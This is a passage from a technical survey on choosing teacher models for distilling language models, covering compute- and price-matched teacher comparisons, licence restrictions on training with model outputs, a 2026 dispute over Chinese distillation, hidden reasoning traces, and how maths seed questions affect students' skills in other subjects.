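Together, the experiments suggest that a small student, or one that will train only briefly, needs answers fairly close to what it would write itself, and that a larger student with more training can use less familiar ones. This fits the results for gpt-oss-120b, which did badly as a teacher in Yang and colleagues' grid but matched DeepSeek-R1 in Shmidman and colleagues' much longer training.

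A developer calculates CAR and RSR before training, and each gives the same ranking however many passes the student will make through the data. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the better dataset for the 7B and 8B students changed between the first pass and the fifth, so no fixed ranking could have been right after both.

RSR also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. That mattered little when all the teachers were capable, but a developer who used it on solutions from a model like Llama-3.1-8B-Base would need to check correctness separately. CAR includes a judgement of quality, but it depends heavily on the reward model. Xu and colleagues tested CAR only on chat, and Yang and colleagues calculated RSR only for maths traces, so there is no evidence yet that either would have predicted GPT-5.3-Codex's poor result as a teacher of agents.

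A teacher's capacity also doesn't reliably predict how well it teaches, since the smallest teacher in the grid was nearly as good as any other, even for the largest student.

A developer can choose a teacher without relying on any of these theories by fine-tuning the actual student on a sample of answers from each candidate, as Guha and colleagues did with 31,600 examples at a time. The trial should make as many passes through the data as the final run, because a shorter trial would tend to favour the teacher whose answers are already familiar to the student.

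## How do cost, licences and hidden reasoning affect the choice of teacher?

Most of the comparisons so far used the same questions for each teacher and did not account for the cost of the answers. But a developer has a budget, and a stronger teacher usually costs more to run. The developer also needs permission to train on the answers, and the owner of a closed model may show only part of its reasoning.

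### Equal computing budgets

In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared a weak, cheap teacher with a strong, expensive one after giving both the same amount of computation. Generating one token with a model of P parameters takes about 2P arithmetic operations. If a developer samples S solutions to each of n questions, and a solution averages W tokens, the total is n × S × W × 2P. Setting the two teachers' totals equal gives

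$$n\,S_{\text{weak}}\,W\,(2P_{\text{weak}})=n\,S_{\text{strong}}\,W\,(2P_{\text{strong}})\quad\Rightarrow\quad S_{\text{weak}}=\frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\,S_{\text{strong}}$$

Gemma2-9B therefore gets three attempts at a question for every one by Gemma2-27B. The formula assumes that both teachers write solutions of the same length, which is reasonable for short answers from two models in one family. That assumption would be badly wrong for some reasoning models. In Shmidman and colleagues' data, for example, DeepSeek-R1's traces were more than four times as long as gpt-oss-120b's.

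Bansal and colleagues tried two budgets. At the low budget, the 27B model made one attempt per question and the 9B model made three. At the high budget, they made 10 and 30. Bansal and colleagues kept the solutions that reached the known answer. The table shows the 9B model's lead in training set coverage and the number of distinct correct solutions per question.

| Seed questions | Budget | Lead in coverage | Lead in distinct correct solutions |
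|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | low | 11% | 86% |
| MATH | high | 6% | 125% |
| GSM8K | low | 8% | 134% |
| GSM8K | high | 1% | 158% |

The 9B model's lead in coverage shrinks as the budget grows, because the stronger model eventually solves most of the same questions. The 9B model's accepted solutions had faulty reasoning more often than the stronger model's, by 7 percentage points on MATH and 2 on GSM8K. Those figures come from hand checks of 50 solutions per model, so the MATH gap amounts to three or four solutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings of 500 solutions showed a similar pattern.

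They then fine-tuned three students on each teacher's solutions. Every figure below is the relative gain from using the 9B model's data instead of the 27B model's:

| Student | MATH, low | MATH, high | GSM8K, low | GSM8K, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

These gains are consistent but small. A relative gain of 6% on a score of 30% is less than two percentage points. The last row is still surprising because the 27B model learned more from a weaker model's solutions than from its own.

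The advantage came from the extra attempts. When each teacher made one attempt per question, the 9B model's data produced worse students than the 27B model's. This is compatible with Toshniwal and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-405B was a much better teacher than Llama-3.1-8B-Base when both supplied the same number of solutions. On an equal computing budget, the 8B model could have made about 50 attempts for each one by the 405B model, or more than 3,200 per question instead of 64. Toshniwal and colleagues did not test whether that many attempts would have closed the 7.8-point gap.

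### Equal prices, and questions without answers

Bansal and colleagues compared closed models by price because their sizes are secret. In August 2024, Google charged $10.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro and $0.30 for the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash, so one solution from Pro cost as much as 35 from Flash. On the MATH training questions, Flash's 35 attempts covered 81% and Pro's single attempt covered 61.1%. Students trained on Flash's data scored higher than those trained on Pro's, by a relative 31.6% for Gemma-7B, 14.4% for Gemma2-9B and 10.9% for Gemma2-27B. With only five attempts by Flash, at a seventh of the price, the gains were 19.1%, 9.8% and 5.7%.

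This test exaggerates how much a developer with more money would gain by choosing Flash. Pro had one attempt at each question, and its dataset left out any question it missed. With ten attempts, Pro would have covered more questions and Flash's lead would probably have been smaller, as in the Gemma experiments. A price also includes whatever margin the owner chooses, so a price ratio of 35 is a poor measure of the difference in computation.

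Checking the answers also helps the cheap teacher. Without filtering, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models were wrong, and the 27B model was then the slightly better teacher. It was still slightly better when a language model judged the solutions, which cut the share of wrong ones to about 25%. Flash stayed ahead of Pro in both cases. In programming, with 324 training problems and the high budget, Gemma-7B did better when trained on the 27B model's data. When the teacher writes new questions, there are no known answers to check against, so the case for a cheap teacher is weaker unless that teacher is already fairly reliable.

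### Is generation a large part of the cost?

In the OpenMathInstruct-2 paper, Toshniwal and colleagues acknowledged that a weaker teacher can be the better choice on a fixed budget. But they argued that developers generate the data only once, and that this is a small part of the computation needed to train a language model.

Whether generating the data takes little compute compared with training depends on what counts as training. By the usual estimate, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. An 8B student that makes four passes through the data, as in the comparison of teachers, needs 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 billion operations for each token in the dataset. The 405B teacher needs 2 × 405 = 810 billion operations to write that token. Generation therefore takes about four times as much compute as fine-tuning, not counting the attempts that the filter rejects.

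Pre-training a model costs far more than generating fine-tuning data with a teacher. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for an 8B model. Writing 14 million solutions of about 240 tokens each with the 405B model takes about 2.7 × 10^21 operations, or 0.4% of that. The share would still be under 4% if the teacher wrote nine rejected attempts for every accepted one. The teacher's cost is therefore small for a company that pre-trains its own models, but it may be the largest expense for a developer who downloads a base model and only fine-tunes it. That developer could instead use a published dataset and pay nothing for generation.

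### An expensive teacher for a cheap one

In *JiuZhang3.0*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write only about 9,300 problems with solutions, each based on a mathematical text such as a web page or a textbook passage. They fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open model, to imitate GPT-4 at this task, then used it to write about 6 million problems with solutions. Mistral-7B, trained on these and on existing datasets, scored 88.6% on GSM8K and 52.8% on MATH.

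They also estimated the cost of their method and of two others: KPMath, a dataset of problems generated by GPT-4, and DeepSeekMath, which depends on pre-training on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text.

| Model | Examples from GPT-4 | Hours on 64 GPUs | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMath-DSMath-7B | 865,000 | not counted | $39,599 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | none | 160 | $52,428 |
| JiuZhang3.0-7B | 10,000 | 24 | $8,480 |

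The estimates use GPT-4 prices of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and $40.96 an hour for a server with eight GPUs. At those prices, GPT-4's examples account for about $616 of JiuZhang3.0's total. If GPT-4 had written all 6 million problems at the same average length, they would have cost about $369,000. The small model wrote them in ten hours for about $3,300.

The saving on generation is convincing, but the comparison of totals is less fair. Zhou and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, which someone else had already paid to train, and the table lists that model's cost as a competitor's. They also used the model to write 700,000 further solutions for the final fine-tuning, which they don't mention in their account of the 24 hours. KPMath's data is private, so they used average token counts from MetaMathQA instead. They acknowledge that all three figures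 are estimates and ask other researchers to publish their true costs.

A smaller experiment compared the quality of the writers. The student trained on 50,000 existing examples plus 100,000 synthetic ones from a single writer. It scored 32.8% on MATH with the specially trained 7B writer, 26.8% with Mixtral and 26.6% with ChatGPT. On GSM8K the differences were only 1.0 and 1.6 points. Zhou and colleagues did not include GPT-4 in this experiment, so it is unclear how much quality they gave up for the lower price. Some of the gain on MATH may come from how they chose GPT-4's examples. They favoured texts whose problems affected a model's parameters in a similar way to the GSM8K and MATH training questions. Choosing texts at random lowered the MATH score to 31.0%, still well above the scores with Mixtral and ChatGPT.

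### Permission to train on the answers

A developer can own a closed model's answers and still be barred from training a competing model on them. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 gives business customers ownership of the output but, with some exceptions, forbids them to use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. If a customer breaks this rule, OpenAI can suspend its access, and the customer loses the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover personal accounts, give users the same ownership and impose a similar ban. They also forbid extracting output automatically.

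Anthropic similarly bars customers from training competing systems without its permission, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Google's Gemini API terms have also forbidden using the service to develop competing models.

These restrictions affect public datasets too. Early in 2024, Toshniwal and colleagues listed seven datasets for fine-tuning models in mathematics. None of the five written with help from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had a permissive licence. They later attributed the restrictive licence of NuminaMath, a large collection of maths questions, to its makers' use of GPT-4o. OpenAI's agreement binds its customers, but it is less clear how the restriction applies to someone who only downloads a dataset that a customer published. JiuZhang3.0 raises a similar doubt, because an open model wrote its 6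 million problems after learning to do so from GPT-4.

Open models also have licences, and some are stricter than others. Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't limit the use of a model's output. DeepSeek released R1 under the equally permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade using the output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1, but any distributed model trained on the output must have a name that begins with "Llama". OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, so their output can be used to train competing models, which OpenAI forbids for the output of its closed models.

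A company that plans to sell a competing model may have to rule out a teacher because its terms forbid that use, however good the teacher is. Matched comparisons found no clear advantage for closed teachers, which suggests that the company often loses little by using an open one. An academic group that never releases a commercial model may face less risk, but if it publishes the data, the teacher's terms may prevent others from using it.

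### The dispute over Chinese models

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of breaking such terms. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of how they develop models. The agencies accept that distillation in general is a legitimate technique.

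Some details of the advisory are hard to interpret. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used at least 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and several of the listed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose licence permits training on its output. These problems do not disprove the main allegation, but they make it harder to tell which models were trained on which others' output.

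China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. Officials from the two countries had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

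The US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement of its effect.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and the examples in the AsiaOne story show that the practice is real. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B further. But documents like these can't show how good Qwen would have been without such data. Finding out would require training the same model with and without it, which only the companies could do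 at full scale.

The dispute matters for the choice between open and closed teachers because DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Kimi K2.5 and the GLM models all come from companies on the list. If the allegations are correct, some of the best open teachers learned partly from closed ones. Comparisons between their datasets would still be valid, because they measure the effect of the text, whatever its origin. But the success of open teachers would be weaker evidence that developers could have managed without any closed models.

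### Summaries instead of reasoning

Anyone who runs an open reasoning model can save its full trace, but most closed models return the final answer with only a summary of the reasoning, or with no reasoning. Withholding the full trace makes it harder for competitors to train on it.

A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning because the student learns from the tokens it is given. Suppose a teacher factors a cubic polynomial by trying 1, −1 and 2 as roots, which all fail, then finding that 3 works and dividing by x − 3. The summary might state only that 3 is a root and give the factors. Training on it makes the student more likely to state a root at that point but doesn't show how to find one, so the student may learn to state wrong roots with confidence.

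Cobbe and colleagues' model did much worse when trained on final answers without the steps. A closed model that hides its reasoning trace usually still gives a worked solution in its final message, so a student trained on its output should lose less than their model did. Xwin-Math lost nothing this way, because its worked solutions came from GPT-4 Turbo, which had no hidden reasoning stage. The missing trace should matter most when the aim is to teach the student to search for a solution and check its own work.

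A closed teacher with hidden reasoning can also cost more than its listed price suggests. OpenAI has billed customers for hidden reasoning tokens as output. If a model reasons for 15,000 tokens and returns an answer of 500, the developer pays for 15,500 tokens but can train on only 500.

Open weights give developers more than the reasoning trace. Training a student to match a teacher's token probabilities, as Mistral's developers did, requires access to those probabilities and not only to the text. Toshniwal and colleagues left out the chat markers to control the format, which developers generally can't do through a model owner's chat service because the service adds the markers itself.

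These differences complicate any comparison between an open and a closed teacher. If the open teacher's data includes full traces and the closed teacher's does not, the students may differ because of what each owner released, even if the teachers are equally good. This may explain GPT-5.3-Codex's poor result as a teacher of agents. Guha and colleagues' comparison with Claude 3.7 is easier to interpret because that model could show its reasoning.

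A fairer experiment would train the student twice on the open teacher's data, once with full traces and once with only final answers. The difference in results would show how much the traces contribute. Researchers could also compare the version without traces with the closed teacher's data on equal terms. None of the experiments with closed teachers described so far included this test.

### Repeating the work later

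Toshniwal and colleagues avoided closed teachers partly for reproducibility, because a closed model's behaviour can change considerably over time. A report that "GPT-4" wrote the data may refer to any of several models, as in Xu and colleagues' comparison. With an open model, anyone can download the same weights years later and sample again. The wording of the new answers will differ because sampling is random, but with the same prompts and settings they come from the same distribution.

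Anyone with enough GPUs can repeat the comparison between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*. The paper's price-matched test, which produced its largest gains, used Gemini 1.5 models. Google has since withdrawn them, so nobody outside the company can repeat that test.

Access can also end for reasons that have nothing to do with research. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool, because it doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It proposed 12 November as the last day. In November, Anthropic clarified which people and businesses fall under its regional restrictions on Claude, and OpenAI began to screen outside services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model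 Access* (2026).

Closed teachers could become even less dependable if American companies follow advice from the NSA, CISA and FBI to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the data is less useful. A researcher who sends 100,000 similar questions for a legitimate comparison might also look suspicious. If the company altered the answers without saying so, the researcher would underestimate the teacher and have no way to know.

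Even with an open teacher, a project is reproducible only if the developer also publishes the questions, prompts, filters and final data. Toshniwal and colleagues released all their correct solutions for OpenMathInstruct-1 and 6.6 million incorrect ones. When the data stays private, as with KPMath, other researchers can't check it for test questions or work out what it cost.

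## What do questions built from GSM8K and MATH leave out?

In most of the mathematics experiments so far, the questions given to the teacher came from GSM8K, MATH or imitations of them, so the students were trained on only a small part of what people ask language models to do. Fine-tuning on mathematics alone tends to improve a student's results on science questions that need calculation, but to worsen its programming and its ability to follow instructions. The choice of questions explains only part of this decline, because reinforcement learning on the same questions does far less harm.

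### How the limits of a seed pass on

Solution augmentation can't widen the range of subjects, because it adds new ways to solve existing questions, such as the one about Weng's babysitting pay, but no new questions.

In question augmentation, the teacher model writes new questions to resemble those in its prompt. The prompt that Toshniwal and colleagues wrote for OpenMathInstruct-2 includes an example in which a question about Olivia buying bagels becomes one about Aiden buying pencils and a notebook. The names, goods and prices change and the calculation gains a step, but the solver still subtracts the cost of the shopping from a sum of money.

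A simple model shows why generating more questions doesn't help. Let π(s) be the share of subject s among the seed questions, and K(s′ | s) the chance that the teacher, when shown a question on s, writes one on s′. The expected share of s′ among the new questions is

$$\pi'(s')=\sum_{s}\pi(s)\,K(s'\mid s)$$

Writing more questions does not change the share that stay on the seed's subjects. If the teacher model keeps to those subjects 99% of the time, about 99% of the new questions will be on them, whether it writes ten thousand or ten million. Using the new questions as seeds for further rounds changes the share slowly, and after five rounds at least 95% would still be on the original subjects.

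Filters also favor questions with answers that are easy to check. Li and colleagues required each new question to have a single number as its answer, and majority voting works only if a script can compare answers. If the teacher model wrote a question that called for a proof or an explanation, these methods would usually discard it. A developer can change the difficulty of the questions more easily than their type. For the revised WizardMath, GPT-4 wrote easier and harder versions of the seed questions.

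Yue and colleagues point out that synthetic data will lack domain coverage if its seeds are not diverse. This nearly follows from the definition of the method. However, a student model trained on such data may not end up narrow, since it already learned about many subjects in pre-training.

Rewording a few seeds can also be worthwhile. One of the sources of agent training tasks that Raoof and colleagues used, the Stack Exchange forum on Tezos, had only 997 distinct tasks. They had a model rewrite these into more than 21,000 versions without changing the underlying problems or widening the range of subjects. When they collected more attempts at the original tasks, results levelled off between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. With the rewritten tasks, a student with 32 billion parameters gained a further 7.7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 over that range.

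### What the two seeds lack

GSM8K requires little knowledge beyond arithmetic. Its questions rely on everyday facts, such as the number of minutes in an hour, but not on scientific ones, such as the boiling point of ethanol. MATH requires more knowledge, such as how the area of a square changes with its side, but it stops at precalculus. It therefore leaves out calculus, differential equations, real analysis and most other university mathematics.

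Neither GSM8K nor MATH includes proof problems, which have no short final answer for a script to check. A student can do well on MATH by finding a pattern in small cases and assuming it holds in general, but this would earn little credit in a proof.

Programming is also missing, even from datasets whose solutions contain code. The Python programs in OpenMathInstruct-1 calculate a number and print it. They give a student no practice in choosing a data structure, handling unexpected input or debugging someone else's program.

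Natural science, medicine, law and history are missing too, as are everyday requests such as summarising a passage or writing a letter in a given format. Researchers measure some of these gaps with benchmarks from other fields. Yue and colleagues used five:

| Benchmark | Size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | 800 questions | applying theorems in mathematics, physics and engineering |
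| MMLU-STEM | about 3,130 questions | exam questions in science and technical subjects |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 questions | the harder part of a set of school science exams |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions | specialist biology, physics and chemistry |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 6,511 questions | 23 varied tasks that earlier language models found difficult |

### Maths models on other subjects

Yue and colleagues' main results include no model trained on OpenMathInstruct-1 or Xwin-Math, so any claim that the narrow seed questions of those datasets produced narrow students is an inference. The results do include other mathematics models, which provide some indirect evidence. Yue and colleagues trained the students in the last two rows of the table themselves.

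| Model | GSM8K | MATH | TheoremQA | MMLU-STEM | ARC | BBH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base model) | 36.2 | 11.2 | 19.2 | 50.1 | 74.2 | 55.7 | 24.7 |
| WizardMath-7B-1.1 | 83.2 | 33.0 | 11.7 | 52.7 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 28.7 |
| Abel-7B-002 | 83.2 | 29.5 | 19.3 | 29.7 | 72.5 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B (base model) | 64.2 | 34.0 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 82.9 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 59.3 | 70.1 | 55.4 | 31.8 |
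| Mistral-7B with public datasets | 83.5 | 37.9 | 22.6 | 57.6 | 79.9 | 62.7 | 29.3 |
| Mistral-7B with WebInstruct | 68.4 | 36.7 | 29.0 | 62.4 | 81.7 | 58.6 | 32.4 |

WizardMath-7B-1.1 scored 83.2% on GSM8K but only 11.7% on TheoremQA, where it answered 60 fewer of the 800 questions correctly than Mistral-7B. Yue and colleagues don't name its base model, but it was probably Mistral-7B. If so, fine-tuning on questions generated from GSM8K and MATH made the model worse at applying theorems. Part of the drop may come from the answer format, because some TheoremQA questions ask for a list or a true-or-false judgement, which models trained on questions from the two benchmarks seldom write.

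On the four other benchmarks, though, WizardMath scored slightly higher than Mistral-7B. Its lead on GPQA is eight questions and could be chance, but those scores don't suggest that the model had lost its knowledge of science.

Abel-7B-002 has the same GSM8K score but the opposite pattern. It matched Mistral-7B on TheoremQA but scored 29.7% on MMLU-STEM, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. It probably hadn't forgotten that much science, because it scored 72.5% on ARC, which also tests science. It may have failed to give its answers in the form MMLU-STEM expected.

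The DeepSeekMath results are easier to interpret because the table includes both the base model and its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning for mathematics raised the MATH score by 10.3 points and the GSM8K score by 18.7. Changes on the other benchmarks were small. TheoremQA fell by 1.6 points and BBH by 4.1, while the three science benchmarks rose by 2 to 3 points each.

Questions built from GSM8K and MATH also seem harmless as part of a broader mixture. The public datasets in the table include about 894,000 maths examples, mostly written by GPT models and built from these benchmarks, along with general chat and programming data. Mistral-7B improved on all seven benchmarks after training on these datasets, although WebInstruct, which Yue and colleagues extracted from web pages, gave higher scores on TheoremQA, MMLU-STEM, ARC and GPQA. But when the student was the larger Mixtral 8x7B, the public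 datasets gave higher scores on every benchmark except TheoremQA. A larger base model may need less science training because it learned more science in pre-training.

### Training on one subject at a time

A fairer test trains the same student on different subjects from one collection. Yue and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to sort WebInstruct's examples by subject:

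| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-STEM | TheoremQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.4 | 15.7 | 51.4 | 17.3 | 77.6 |
| Maths only | 52.9 | 27.3 | 51.6 | 21.7 | 74.1 |
| Science only | 54.4 | 23.7 | 58.9 | 21.0 | 83.6 |
| Other subjects | 59.4 | 20.8 | 55.3 | 21.1 | 79.4 |

The base model's scores differ from those in the previous table, presumably because it was tested under different conditions, so only comparisons within this table are reliable.

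Training on maths data raised the MATH score by 11.6 points, left MMLU-STEM flat and lowered ARC by 3.5 points. Training on science data raised all five scores, including MATH by 8.0 points. Science data helped with maths much more than maths data helped with science, perhaps because many science problems contain some maths, while few maths problems contain any science. Data from subjects outside maths and science gave the highest score on GSM8K.

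Training on the maths subset raised the GSM8K score by 5.5 points, or about 70 of 1,319 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. Yue and colleagues do not count this as a significant gain, and conclude that training on one maths dataset may not generalise well even to other maths benchmarks. Their claim that maths alone did little for science is better supported. However, the drop on ARC is about 40 questions from one training run, and mathematics is by far the largest subject in WebInstruct, so the subsets may also have differed in size.

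This experiment also does not directly test GSM8K and MATH as seeds. The maths subset came from many websites and covered a wider range of questions than either benchmark, and it raised TheoremQA scores more than the science subset did. If broad maths data did not improve MMLU-STEM scores, data generated from GSM8K and MATH would probably do no better with the same student model.

### Transfer between maths, code and science

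The much larger set of experiments in OpenThoughts points to a different conclusion. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, 14 of science questions and 22 of maths questions. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the benchmarks were the same as in their comparison of teachers, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers. The table gives the student's average score in each subject. The first row, for the student before this training, is an average of its scores elsewhere in the paper.

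| Subject of questions | Source | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Maths | MATH part of OpenMathInstruct-2 | 12.4 | 58.8 | 45.6 |
| Maths | NuminaMath-1.5 | 11.4 | 58.5 | 45.0 |
| Maths | AutoMathText | 8.7 | 55.5 | 46.6 |
| Maths | MATH's own questions | 8.9 | 52.4 | 37.4 |
| Code | OpenCodeReasoning | 27.5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| Code | Code golf questions from Stack Exchange | 25.3 | 50.9 | 40.7 |
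| Science | Organic chemistry textbooks | 8.4 | 52.1 | 45.3 |
| Science | Physics questions from Stack Exchange | 11.9 | 50.9 | 43.2 |

Maths questions improved the student's science results as much as science questions did. The student's science average was 45.3 with the best science source, 45.6 with the best maths source, and 46.6 with AutoMathText, whose questions a model wrote from mathematical texts. Even programming questions raised that average by 11 points.

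Since such different questions all helped, much of the gain probably came from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces and not from facts in the questions. Pre-training had already given the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a good deal of scientific knowledge, and practice in working through problems at length would have helped it use that knowledge. Yue and colleagues trained their student mostly on much shorter worked answers, which may be why their maths data improved its science performance so little.

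The two science benchmarks also favoured maths data. JEEBench draws on the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which covers mathematics as well as physics and chemistry, so a student model that improves at mathematics will score higher on it without understanding science any better. GPQA Diamond has no mathematics section, but many of its physics and chemistry questions involve calculation.

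Training on any of the 22 maths sources lowered the student's programming score, from 17.3 to 12.5 at best. The lack of programming questions can't be the whole reason, since 18 of the 27 programming sources also lowered the score. Questions about writing SQL database queries brought it down to 7.0. Learning to write long traces may disrupt a small model's programming unless the training questions are close to those in the test, as the competition problems in OpenCodeReasoning were.

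Results also varied widely within a subject. The student's maths average ranged from 38.6 to 58.8 across the 22 maths sources, and two sources left the student worse at maths than before training. A developer who replaces GSM8K and MATH with an arbitrary set of other maths questions could easily do worse.

### The best maths source grew from MATH

Judging by its name and the paper it cites, the top-ranked maths source appears to be the part of OpenMathInstruct-2 that Llama-3.1-405B generated from MATH. It led on the average of all eight benchmarks and came second among the maths sources on science, only about one standard error behind AutoMathText. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a student model trained on data from narrow seeds must have narrow abilities. Questions generated from a single benchmark did better than nearly every collection with wider origins, including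 one built from MathPile, a large body of mathematical text.

The imitations also did better than the MATH questions they were generated from. A student trained on the original questions scored 6.4 points lower in maths, 8.2 lower in science and 3.5 lower in programming. MATH has at most 12,500 questions, and Guha and colleagues repeated the questions from small sources until they had 31,600, so each MATH question must have appeared at least 2.5 times on average. The imitations may have done better only because they included more distinct questions. That would still be an advantage of generating new questions, but it would not mean that the new questions were individually better.

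Training on all of OpenMathInstruct-2, which includes questions built from GSM8K, gave scores 3.6 points lower in maths and 6.5 points lower in science than training on its MATH part alone. The GSM8K-style questions were probably too easy to draw much reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. For a student model learning long reasoning, GSM8K's low difficulty may therefore be a greater limitation than MATH's narrow range of subjects.

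Another pair of sources suggests that the seed matters when the method stays the same. Both appear to use MetaMath's way of rewording questions. The one that started from NuminaMath, a wider collection with many competition problems, led to scores of 56.3 in maths and 42.5 in science. The one named only after MetaMath, whose original seeds were GSM8K and MATH, led to 48.4 and 35.3. If the names correctly indicate the methods and seeds, starting from NuminaMath raised the scores by about 8 points in maths and 7 in science.

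The experiment's maths benchmarks were AIME, AMC and a sample of MATH, so questions generated from MATH resemble the test more than most of the alternatives do, even if none are near-copies of test questions. The sources might rank differently on a benchmark of proofs or university mathematics, which the experiment did not include.

### One source, two kinds of agent task

It is clearer with agents that a source of tasks can help much more with one kind of work than another. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources, using GLM-4.7 as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student throughout. The table shows the four best sources, the worst one, and the student before training.

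| Task source | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | OT-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| SWE-Smith | 32.3 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| Super User (Stack Exchange) | 13.3 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| Tezos (Stack Exchange) | 16.3 | 16.9 | 9.4 |
| IssueTasks | 24.0 | 16.4 | 6.7 |
| AgentTuning-OS | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

SWE-Smith consists of synthetic software faults much like the real ones in SWE-Bench Verified, and the student trained on it was by far the best at repairing the real ones. Super User's questions are about how to do things with a computer, so they are closer to the command-line work in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The student trained on them succeeded in 29 of 267 attempts on that benchmark, compared with 17 for SWE-Smith's student, but repaired fewer than half as many software faults.

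Both students still improved on the benchmark that did not resemble their training tasks. Training on Super User raised the score for software repair from 5.3 to 13.3. All these tasks require some of the same skills, such as issuing a command and reading the output, and the student that had not yet learned them failed nearly every task.

That shared part can help a student surprisingly much on other kinds of task. Raoof and colleagues built their final dataset from the four best sources, so it included software faults, computer questions and cryptocurrency questions. They tested a 32B student on five benchmarks they had not used to design the dataset. Training raised its score from 6.8% to 47.8% on MedAgentBench, where an agent works with simulated medical records, and from 9.3% to 44.0% on a set of financial research tasks. Gains were much smaller where the student already worked fairly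 well as an agent, as on the Aider Polyglot programming exercises, where its score rose from 28.9% to 32.4%. Another model, Nemotron-Terminal-32B, scored 62.6% on MedAgentBench after training on different data, so the student still had much room to improve.

### Reinforcement learning on the same questions

In all these experiments, students learned by imitating another model's text. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one base model in different ways on the same 47,000 maths problems to find out whether the questions or the imitation cause a loss of other skills. The problems came from MATH and from DeepScaler, another collection of maths questions with known answers.

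For supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B answered the questions and the researchers kept the answers that reached the known result. They made one dataset with the teacher's long reasoning and another with the reasoning mode switched off. For reinforcement learning, they used no teacher. The student, Qwen3-14B-Base, wrote 16 answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for each correct one and 0 for the rest. Their method, GRPO, compares each reward with the others for the same question:

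$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more probable and those with a negative A_i less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an A_i of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the student learns nothing from that question.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no reasoning mode | Reinforcement learning |
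|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition maths | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | competition maths | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | competition maths | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad maths | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | specialist science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
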